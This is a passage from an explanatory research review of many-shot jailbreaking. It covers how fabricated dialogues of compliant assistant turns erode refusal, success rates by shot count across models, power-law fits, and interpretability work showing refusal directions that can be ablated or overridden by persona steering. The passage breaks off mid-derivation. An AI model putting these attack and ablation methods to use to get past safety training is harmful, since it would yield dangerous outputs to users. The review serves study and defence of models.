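# Why Many-Shot and Long-Context Jailbreaks Work: Diluted Safety Signals or In-Context Learning

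## How models refuse, and two explanations of why long prompts undo refusal

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The prompt contains a made-up conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and it ends with the request the attacker wants answered. Each question-and-answer pair is a *shot*, or demonstration. The model usually still refuses after a handful of shots but often answers after a few hundred.

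Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this attack on the leading models of the time. Against Claude 2.0, it failed with five shots and worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 shots were enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as well. Those models are now outdated, but in May 2026 *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* still described the mechanism behind the attack as unexplained.

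There are two main explanations for why long prompts undo refusal. A long context may weaken the internal signals that produce refusal. Alternatively, the model may learn a new pattern of behaviour from the examples in the prompt, much as it would learn a translation task, and this pattern may override refusal. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model when it refuses.

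### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Hundreds of shots would not have fitted in the earlier windows.

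Current chat models are nearly all *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments). This vector is the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$ as $x_i^{(l)}$, and a layer then does this:

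$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention *heads*, and each head takes a weighted average over the current position and all earlier ones:

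$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is what the head reads from position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to that position. The weights sum to one, so any weight on new text reduces the weight on old text. The reduction can be small, because a head that scores one passage far above everything else can keep most of its weight there even after thousands of irrelevant tokens are added.

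Many interpretability researchers work from the hypothesis that models represent concepts, or *features*, as directions in this space of vectors. To read off how strongly a feature is present, one projects the vector onto the feature's direction. Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement that goes by the name *superposition*. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The price of "nearly" is some crosstalk. Suppose the vector is a sum of features, $x = \sum_k a_k f_k$, each with strength $a_k$ and a direction $f_k$ of length one. Reading feature $r$ then gives

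$$f_r \cdot x = a_r + \sum_{k \ne r} a_k\,(f_r \cdot f_k)$$

The second term is interference from the other active features. Whether it stays negligible depends on how many there are and how their overlaps add up or cancel.

### Safety training and learning from examples

A model trained only on raw text will continue almost anything. Developers then train it further, on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the format of this training matters a lot, because special tokens label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and the model learns to treat the labels differently. User text can contain anything, but assistant text in training usually shows an assistant that follows instructions within limits on harmful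 output. A many-shot jailbreak departs from this pattern because it consists largely of assistant turns that no safety-trained assistant would have written.

*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will supply the French. Researchers first demonstrated the ability in GPT-3. Users rely on it constantly, but the definition also covers patterns that developers would not want a model to pick up.

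### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether the model refuses.

Finding it takes little more than subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's text, where the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer. For each layer and each of these positions they averaged the vectors over the harmful requests, averaged them over the harmless ones, and took the difference:

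$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the harmful mean and $\nu$ the harmless mean. This yields one candidate per layer and position. They kept the candidate that worked best on a small validation set.

A difference of means could easily be a mere correlate of refusal, so the evidence that counts comes from intervention. With $\hat r$ for the candidate scaled to length one, *removal* subtracts the part of every vector that lies along it, at all layers and positions:

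$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

Removing $r$ sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests that the models had almost always refused, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe removal as a test of necessity and addition as a test of sufficiency. The directions they extracted from compressed versions of two Llama models passed both tests.

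Researchers debating why long prompts undo refusal can measure the quantity $\hat r^{\top} x$, the *refusal component*. In Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that this component was higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, mostly in the later layers. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages, models refusal as occurring when the component exceeds some threshold $\tau$. If so, a prompt can defeat refusal by leaving the component too low, without changing the refusal mechanism itself.

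Arditi and colleagues found one kind of prompt that works in roughly this way. They used a string of seemingly meaningless text, optimised to stop the model from refusing when appended to a harmful request. They then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the string was added, their attention shifted to it and the refusal component dropped to about the level of a harmless request. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. Drawing attention away from a request can therefore plausibly switch refusal off, but adding a little text is not enough by itself. The experiment covered one model and one string found by optimisation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary long text.

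### More than one direction, and a separate signal for harm

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtraction and found cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Even perpendicular directions were not always independent. When they removed one, another could still weaken in later layers, because the layers in between mix the directions. They still found several directions that met a stricter criterion, which requires that removing either of two directions leave the other's expression unchanged. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing four or more of these together defeated refusal more often than removing the original direction.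 A study that tracks only one refusal component may therefore miss part of what happens to refusal.

The more useful refinement here is to separate recognising harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal vectors at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the vectors cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to comply. A few template tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

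To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions are different, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's internal representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Shifting it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, although the same shift makes the model refuse when it is given the request without the question.

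A jailbreak can thus suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three types of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that assign the model a rule-breaking persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Requests hidden in computer code lowered both. Automated rewording lowered the harmfulness signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal stayed active. The refusal signal therefore does not perfectly predict what a model will do. Chua and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, but multi-turn attacks, which spread over several exchanges, are probably the most similar. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that in these attacks, harmful and harmless inputs stay easier to tell apart along harmfulness directions than along refusal-related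 ones.

### Two explanations

As rough bookkeeping, one can write the odds that a model complies with the final request as a contest between two quantities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = C - R$$

$R$ stands for everything inside the model that pushes towards refusal, and $C$ for everything that pushes towards answering. Real models may not simply add these influences together, but the notation makes the disagreement precise. The *weak-signal explanation* is that $R$ falls because safety-relevant information has less influence in a long context. The *learning explanation* is that $C$ rises because the model learns a behaviour from the examples that competes with refusal.

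The weak-signal explanation has three versions, each proposing a different mechanism. In the attention version, each head's attention weights have a fixed total, so as the prompt grows, the heads that feed the refusal direction give a smaller share to the text that should trigger refusal. They therefore write less into the residual stream. The interference version attributes the problem to superposition. A long and varied context activates many features, and their small overlaps with the refusal direction add up until they distort the signal read from it. In the position version, if developers ran safety training mostly on short conversations, the model never learned to refuse requests that arrive 50,000 tokens in, and refusal may not carry over to that position.

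Some of the best evidence that length can weaken safety comes from *guardrails*, separate classifiers that screen text for harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) buried short harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations. As inputs grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the average detection rate fell by 51 percentage points. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, so that nothing diluted it, detection fell by only 18 points. Most of the drop therefore came from dilution, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to length-related effects such as unfamiliar positions.

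The result may not carry over from guardrails, which classify text, to chat models. It also conflicts with the attention version in one respect. A many-shot jailbreak contains harmful text from beginning to end, so it resembles the repeated passages more than the Wikipedia filler. Any loss of attention would therefore have to affect something the shots do not supply, such as the final request or the system's instructions, rather than harmful content in general.

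For chat models, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) makes the boldest claim on the weak-signal side, that context length itself is a main cause of safety failures even when the context is entirely benign. But the benign text in that attack is on a theme related to the harmful goal, so length is not the only thing that changes. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), which compares many-shot prompts of different lengths, also points to basic limits in how models process long contexts.

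The learning explanation was the first of the two to be applied to many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic called the attack a special case of in-context learning, and Ackerman and Panickssery write that in-context learning overrides safety training. Anil and colleagues offered this explanation only as a hypothesis. Their main evidence was that harmful answers become more likely with added shots along a power law, the same kind of curve that describes improvement on harmless tasks. Research on function vectors, the activations in which models carry a demonstrated task, gives the hypothesis a possible mechanism.

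Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, came close to showing that a competing behaviour can override refusal while the refusal signal stays in place, though they edited activations instead of prompting with examples. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%. The persona direction is far from the opposite of the refusal direction (their cosine is −0.18), so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal signal. Adding extra refusal signal at an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at two late layers brought them back to 66%, and removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored them almost completely. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but does not express it. However, more than half of the altered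 model's outputs were incoherent, and they tested only two small models. Their results are better evidence that refusal can be overridden this way than that many-shot prompts do so.

The two explanations make different predictions in three places.

| Test | Weak-signal explanation | Learning explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long harmless filler before a harmful request | Refusal weakens as the filler grows | Refusal holds, because the filler demonstrates no harmful compliance |
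| A few potent examples in a short prompt | Little effect, because the context is short | Compliance rises anyway |
| Internal activations | The refusal component falls with length, whatever the text is about | A representation of the demonstrated behaviour grows; the refusal component stays high, or falls only when the examples show compliance |

Plain prose is a better filler than dialogue for the filler test, because a long run of harmless questions that the assistant answers still demonstrates answering. The versions of the weak-signal explanation also imply different results for this test. Filler made of a single repeated sentence should draw attention away from the request while activating few new features, so it should weaken refusal under the attention version and do so much less under the interference version. Under the position version, the content of the filler should hardly matter.

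The activation test can also mislead, because either explanation could account for a fall in the refusal component during a many-shot prompt. The fall could mean that the safety signal is weaker, but learning could also cause it if the examples change what the model represents the assistant as about to do. The harmfulness signal might help distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal had hardly changed in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. If examples in a prompt act somewhat as fine-tuning does, the model should still register harm even though it no longer refuses. If the context instead diluted the whole request, both signals should weaken.

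Both explanations can be true at once. Every added shot lengthens the prompt and supplies another example, so $R$ can fall while $C$ rises. A curve of attack success against the number of shots shows only the difference between them. The two effects can also reinforce each other, because if length alone has already lowered $R$, fewer examples are needed to overcome it.

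## How attack success grows with the number of examples

Most of the evidence on how many-shot jailbreaks scale still comes from Anil and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. They increased the number of shots, kept everything else as constant as they could, and measured how readily the model gave a harmful answer. They tested the GPT, Llama and Mistral models on only one task, and they left out Google's models, which did not provide the token probabilities that some measurements need.

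### Tasks, judges and success rates

They used three kinds of task. The *malicious use cases* are harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, and the attack succeeds if the model answers them. The *malevolent personality* task consists of yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the *opportunities to insult* task, the questions are harmless, but the shots show an assistant insulting the user, and the attack succeeds if the model does the same.

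Only the malicious use cases test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A long prompt that only weakened the model's safety signals might make insults possible, but a model asked for advice on buying a guitar would still just give the advice. The insults must therefore come from the examples, which means the model is learning from its prompt, at least on this task. The same argument doesn't work for harmful requests, because a model that had only stopped refusing would answer those too.

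For the malicious use cases, Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about 12 hand-labelled examples and had it classify each answer as a refusal or as potentially harmful. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. For the insults, they asked Claude 2.0 whether the answer was rude.

The researchers mostly doubled the number of shots at each step, from 1 up to 128, with a maximum of 205 on the malicious use cases. The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. They made the shorter prompts by cutting shots from the start of the longest one, so that the final question stayed the same and the lengths could be compared. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in each category.

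| Shots | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 32 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 13.7 |
| 128 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| 205 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 39.1 |

Attack success barely changes up to 8 shots, and most of the growth comes after 16. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau. They gave no error bars, but every percentage in the original is a multiple of 1/256, so each cell probably reflects 256 questions. That would give a figure near 50% a margin of error of about six points. Success in the discrimination category may therefore have been levelling off by 128 shots, while the other three categories were clearly still rising.

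The other tasks needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models.

Other members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 31% of the time. The best of the other attacks that need no access to a model's internals had succeeded 2% of the time. Success again grew with the number of shots. The 31% is near the bottom of the range in the table, but the requests, the judge and the source of the examples all differed, so there is little reason to expect the levels to match.

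### The power law

Success rates are a blunt measure when they are close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also took harmful answers written in advance and measured the probability that the model assigned to them. They reported the *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A value of 0 means that the model is certain to give exactly this answer, and each additional unit divides the probability by about 2.7. Averaged over questions and over choices of examples, it followed this curve:

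$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of shots. $C$ sets the starting level, because the right-hand side equals $C + K$ at one shot. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as $n$ increases, and $K$ is the floor it approaches.

If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

$$\log(\text{negative log-likelihood}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

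Researchers therefore plot these results with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a plot, $\log C$ is the intercept, the height of the line at one shot, and $\alpha$ is the slope, written as a positive number even though the line falls. If $K$ is above zero, the line flattens towards the floor.

The formula also gives the number of shots an attack needs. With $K = 0$, bringing the negative log-likelihood down to a level $L$ takes

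$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $L = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. If $C$ is 4, the attack needs $8^2 = 64$ shots. If safety training doubles $C$ to 8, it needs $16^2 = 256$. In general, doubling $C$ multiplies the required shots by $2^{1/\alpha}$, so raising the intercept gives more protection when the slope is shallow. The attack still works with enough shots, though, and a longer context window can make room for them. If training instead raises the floor $K$, $L - K$ replaces $L$ in the formula, and no number of shots is enough once $K$ is at least as large as $L$. It therefore matters whether training changes the intercept or the slope, and Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training changed mainly the intercept.

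A smooth law like this can produce what looks like a sudden failure. With $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a one-word answer, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% at one shot, 6% at 8, 14% at 16, 37% at 64 and 61% at 256. Someone who tested at most four or five shots would probably conclude that the model was safe. The late rise in the table of success rates could therefore occur without any threshold at which a safety mechanism breaks.

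Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B. They used three collections of harmful requests and one of insults, with 100 final questions each. They increased the number of shots in steps of two up to 48, the most that would reliably fit in their 8,192-token limit. In the original study, Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-likelihood over all the tokens of an answer, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. If all the answers were equally long, averaging would shrink $C$ and $K$ but leave $\alpha$ unchanged, so slopes are roughly comparable between the two studies but intercepts are not.

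### Is it really a power law?

The simple formula has an obvious defect at the low end, since $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite at zero shots. Anil and colleagues found that a *bounded power law* was more accurate for small $n$:

$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

At zero shots, the bounded power law equals $C + K$, which is finite. Additional shots change little while $n$ is well below the constant $n_c$, and once $n$ is well above it, the curve behaves like the ordinary power law. However, the bounded version has one more adjustable parameter, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the better fit.

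Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared both formulas with a logistic curve and a formula derived from Bayes' rule. They tested seven Gemma and Llama chat models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, on multiple-choice reasoning, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaks. The average error was 16.0% of the mean probability for the logistic curve and 16.8% for the plain power law, with the other two in between, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The results support the claim that harmful answers become steadily more likely as shots are added, with each doubling having a broadly similar effect. They do not single out the power law as the correct formula, so predicting a power law is only modest evidence for an explanation of the attack.

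### What changes the intercept and the slope

Anil and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt's formatting: swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope. They also seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the altered prompts looked less like the conversations used in safety training.

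Unfamiliar labels do little to hinder the attack, and an experiment on the model's internals suggests why. Anil and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits, and compared the residual stream at those words with a direction that separates "user" from "assistant". Over the first few exchanges, the representation of each new word moved towards the role it stood for. The model inferred each speaker's role from the pattern of the conversation, which is a form of in-context learning.

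The finding that formatting changes affect the intercept but not the slope may not generalise beyond insults, which were all that Anil and colleagues tested it on. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the standard role labels with made-up ones, the slope for insults also stayed the same (0.013 in both conditions). But on all three collections of harmful requests, the only other setting tested in the two studies, the made-up labels made the slope significantly shallower, and the attack almost stopped working. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the attack still worked for insults.

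Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models generally had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer shots to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. This fits the learning explanation well, because larger models are often better at learning from examples. It fits less well with the idea that long contexts overwhelm a model, since one would expect larger models to handle long contexts better.

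The relationship with size is not the same on every task. On two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), Anil and colleagues fitted an older family of models with a formula that also includes the number of parameters $N$:

$$C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

The first term is the bounded power law, with the same exponent for every model. Model size affects only the second term, which replaces the floor $K$. A lower floor can make a curve look steeper on a log-log plot even when the exponent is the same, so some apparent differences in slope could be differences in $K$. But this formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so it cannot explain all of the effect of model size on harmful behaviour.

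### When likelihood and success rate disagree

The negative log-likelihood concerns one particular answer, word for word. The success rate counts any answer that a judge considers harmful. For a harmful answer $a$, the two are related as follows:

$$-\log P(a) = -\log P(\text{comply}) - \log P(a \mid \text{comply})$$

The first term on the right reflects whether the model complies, and the second reflects whether a complying model words its answer in exactly this way. For a long answer the second term is very large. In the plots for malicious use cases, the totals run from about 400 to 560, so the model has practically no chance of producing the reference answer word for word, even at shot counts where it answers a third of the requests.

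Part of the power law measured on harmful requests may reflect the model picking up a writing style, with refusal playing a small role. Suppose the chance of complying with a request rises from 1% to 50%. The first term then falls by about 4. If the total falls by just 5%, from 400 to 380, most of that drop of 20 would have to come from the second term, as the model gets better at predicting the style, length and layout of answers like the ones it has just read. The first term can fall further for a request that the model was almost certain to refuse.

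The yes-or-no personality questions mostly avoid this problem, because there is almost no wording to predict beyond the answer itself. The power law also held for these questions on all five models. This is the cleanest evidence for the law, but the task does not involve refusing a request.

With made-up labels, the harmful answers in one of Ackerman and Panickssery's collections became more likely as shots were added. The slope was 0.022, steeper than for any other collection under that condition. Yet at 48 shots, both judges still rated 99% of the model's actual responses as appropriate. With the standard labels, they rated 44–46% of responses to the same questions as inappropriate. An increase in the likelihood of harmful answers is evidence that the prompt is influencing the model, but it does not show that the attack works.

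Success rates also have problems, most of which come from how answers are judged. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) scored the same answers by looking for refusal phrases and by asking the classifier Llama Guard 3 whether the content was harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B at 32 shots on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate was 46% when judged by refusal phrases and 9% when judged by Llama Guard 3. Instead of openly refusing, the model often avoided the question with harmless, loosely related text. A classifier can also overcount successes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a many-shot prompt is full of harmful text, so a model that merely repeats some of it can register as a success without answering the question. This is most likely with models whose abilities have deteriorated, and researchers who edit a model's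 internals to study the attack need to watch for it.

### How newer models respond

Anil and colleagues briefed other developers on the attack, so later models may have been trained against it. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 specifically for safety in long contexts. Ma and colleagues tested five open models from 2024. The table shows how often the plain many-shot attack succeeded against each model on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3. They tried each request three times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded, which raises all the figures somewhat. Dashes mark prompts that were too long for the model.

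| Model | 8 shots | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 43.7 | 45.4 | 48.1 | 50.8 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | – | – |

Not every model shows the steady growth seen in Claude 2.0. Success against Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 shots and then fell slightly. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not make good use of very long prompts, or that its safety training included many-shot attacks of particular lengths. The results for GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model, are more informative about the mechanism. Success rose from about 1% with no shots to 34% with 8, and making the prompt sixteen times longer added nothing. If prompt length were the cause, one would expect little success at 8 shots and more as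 the prompt grew. A handful of examples seems to have been enough to trigger the behaviour, with little more for the model to learn from the rest.

Larger and more recent models resist the attack better, but they are not immune. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes a defence and also reports success rates without it. Without the defence, the success rate rose to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 as shots increased to 256. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, while Llama-3.1-8B again peaked at 64 shots, at 63.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both around 10%. The paper labels these two results as 32-shot, but the Llama and Qwen figures in the same table match their peaks at 64 and 256 shots, so the number of shots used for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro is uncertain.

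A model with a low success rate for many-shot attacks can still be easy to jailbreak by other means. About 10% of many-shot prompts succeeded against GPT-4o, but an automated attacker that adapts over several turns succeeded in 89% of attempts against the same model. Success rates are also not comparable between studies. On AdvBench, with the same judge, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded 11% in Ma and colleagues' experiment but was 43.5% in this paper. The choice of examples and other details of the set-up evidently matter a great deal, so the safest comparisons are between different numbers of shots within one study.

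In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, reasoning models that write out their thinking before they answer. Neither model had been trained against these attacks. On harmful requests, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rewording the requests raised this to as much as 25%, though many of the reworded versions were ambiguous enough that answering them was arguably acceptable.

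Their arithmetic experiments avoid that ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues gave the models sums to solve and told them to ignore a marked block of text. The block contained examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every sum. Longer blocks made the attack succeed more often. For a block of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models did more reasoning. In one version, where the examples multiplied the correct answer by seven, a little reasoning at first made the attack more effective, presumably because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern. Like the insults, these errors have to come from the examples, since losing track of the instructions would not by itself lead a model to answer 42.

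None of these models is still at the frontier, and the published evidence on closed models is mostly success rates. Several developers do not let outsiders see token probabilities, so independent researchers cannot measure the slope directly. A 12% success rate at 256 shots could mean that newer training has flattened the curve, or only that it has raised the starting point, in which case longer prompts would eventually overcome the training.

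## Why the growth follows a power law

The main evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning is that jailbreaks and harmless tasks produce curves of the same shape. Anil and colleagues tested models on six harmless benchmarks, including LogiQA (logical reasoning), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and CommonsenseQA. On all six, the negative log-likelihood of the expected answer fell roughly as a power law as they added examples. If jailbreaks and harmless tasks rely on the same circuits, developers will struggle to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples in general.

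This comparison is indirect because Anil and colleagues ran the harmless benchmarks on the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, but ran the attacks on safety-trained models. A base model has no safety training for a long prompt to weaken, so its curves presumably reflect in-context learning. Curves of the same shape in safety-trained models could still have a different cause.

Power laws are common in language models, so finding one in two places is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. Anil and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss on ordinary text falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens, even with no demonstrations in the prompt. They claim only "some evidence" for a common mechanism, which seems about right.

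### Power laws from averaging

Each point on a many-shot curve is an average over many questions and many choices of examples. Suppose that the negative log-likelihood for any single question falls exponentially, as $e^{-\lambda n}$, with a high rate $\lambda$ for some questions and a low one for others. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, uses a classical result about such averages. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$, then

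$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda n}\big] = (1 + bn)^{-a}$$

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted, with $n_c = 1/b$, $\alpha = a$ and a floor of zero. The average follows a power law here even though no individual question does, because the quick questions soon contribute almost nothing to it and the slow ones dominate at high shot counts.

Power laws also appear with a different kind of jailbreak, which repeats a request until one attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. However, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that results averaged over 159 HarmBench requests followed a power law in $k$ for several frontier models of the time, because a long tail of requests had a very small $p$. Llama 3 8B lacked that tail and showed no power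 law. The model learns nothing from one attempt to the next and the prompt does not fill up with examples, so neither explanation of many-shot jailbreaking applies to these attacks.

Novikov also derives power laws without averaging over learners. Suppose a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up, and the $k$-th most common situation occurs with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$. After $D$ encounters, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation falls as $D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$. The exponent therefore depends on the environment, and if all situations are equally common, the same learner produces an exponential curve instead. A third derivation uses gradient descent, where different components of the error shrink at different speeds. Novikov concludes that we cannot infer a learner's internal structure from an observed curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically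 compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes two separate ways that power laws arise in neural networks.

These results mostly concern learning through training, but the mathematics also applies to learning from a prompt, so the similarity between harmful and harmless curves is weak evidence on its own. A better argument would predict the details of the curve from a specific mechanism inside a transformer.

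### A toy model with one averaging head

Anil and colleagues try to explain the power law with a toy model of in-context learning. The model simplifies earlier findings that a few attention heads carry a demonstrated task. For example, a prompt might pair objects with colours, such as banana with yellow and grass with green, and end with "sky". In the early layers, the toy model gathers the information in each shot onto the shot's last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all these last tokens and writes their average into the final question. The remaining layers produce the answer, and the examples affect it only through what that head wrote.

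Let $v_i$ be the vector the head would write if it gave all its attention to shot $i$. With $n$ shots it writes

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

If the shots are independent random draws, the $v_i$ have some mean $v$ and covariance matrix $V$. The average $h_n$ then has mean $v$ for every $n$, and covariance $V/n$. In this model, extra shots therefore reduce the noise in the head's output but don't strengthen the average signal. With 64 shots, the standard deviation is an eighth of what it is with one.

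Now let $x$ represent the final question and let $f(x + h_n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer. For large $n$, $h_n$ is close to $v$, so a Taylor expansion around $x + v$ is accurate:

$$f(x+h_n) \approx f(x+v) + \nabla f^{\top}(h_n - v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_n - v)^{\top} H\,(h_n - v)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, both at $x+v$. Averaging over random choices of shots removes the linear term, because $h_n - v$ averages to zero. The quadratic term depends on the covariance, which gives

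$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x+h_n) \approx f(x+v) + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HV)}{2n}$$

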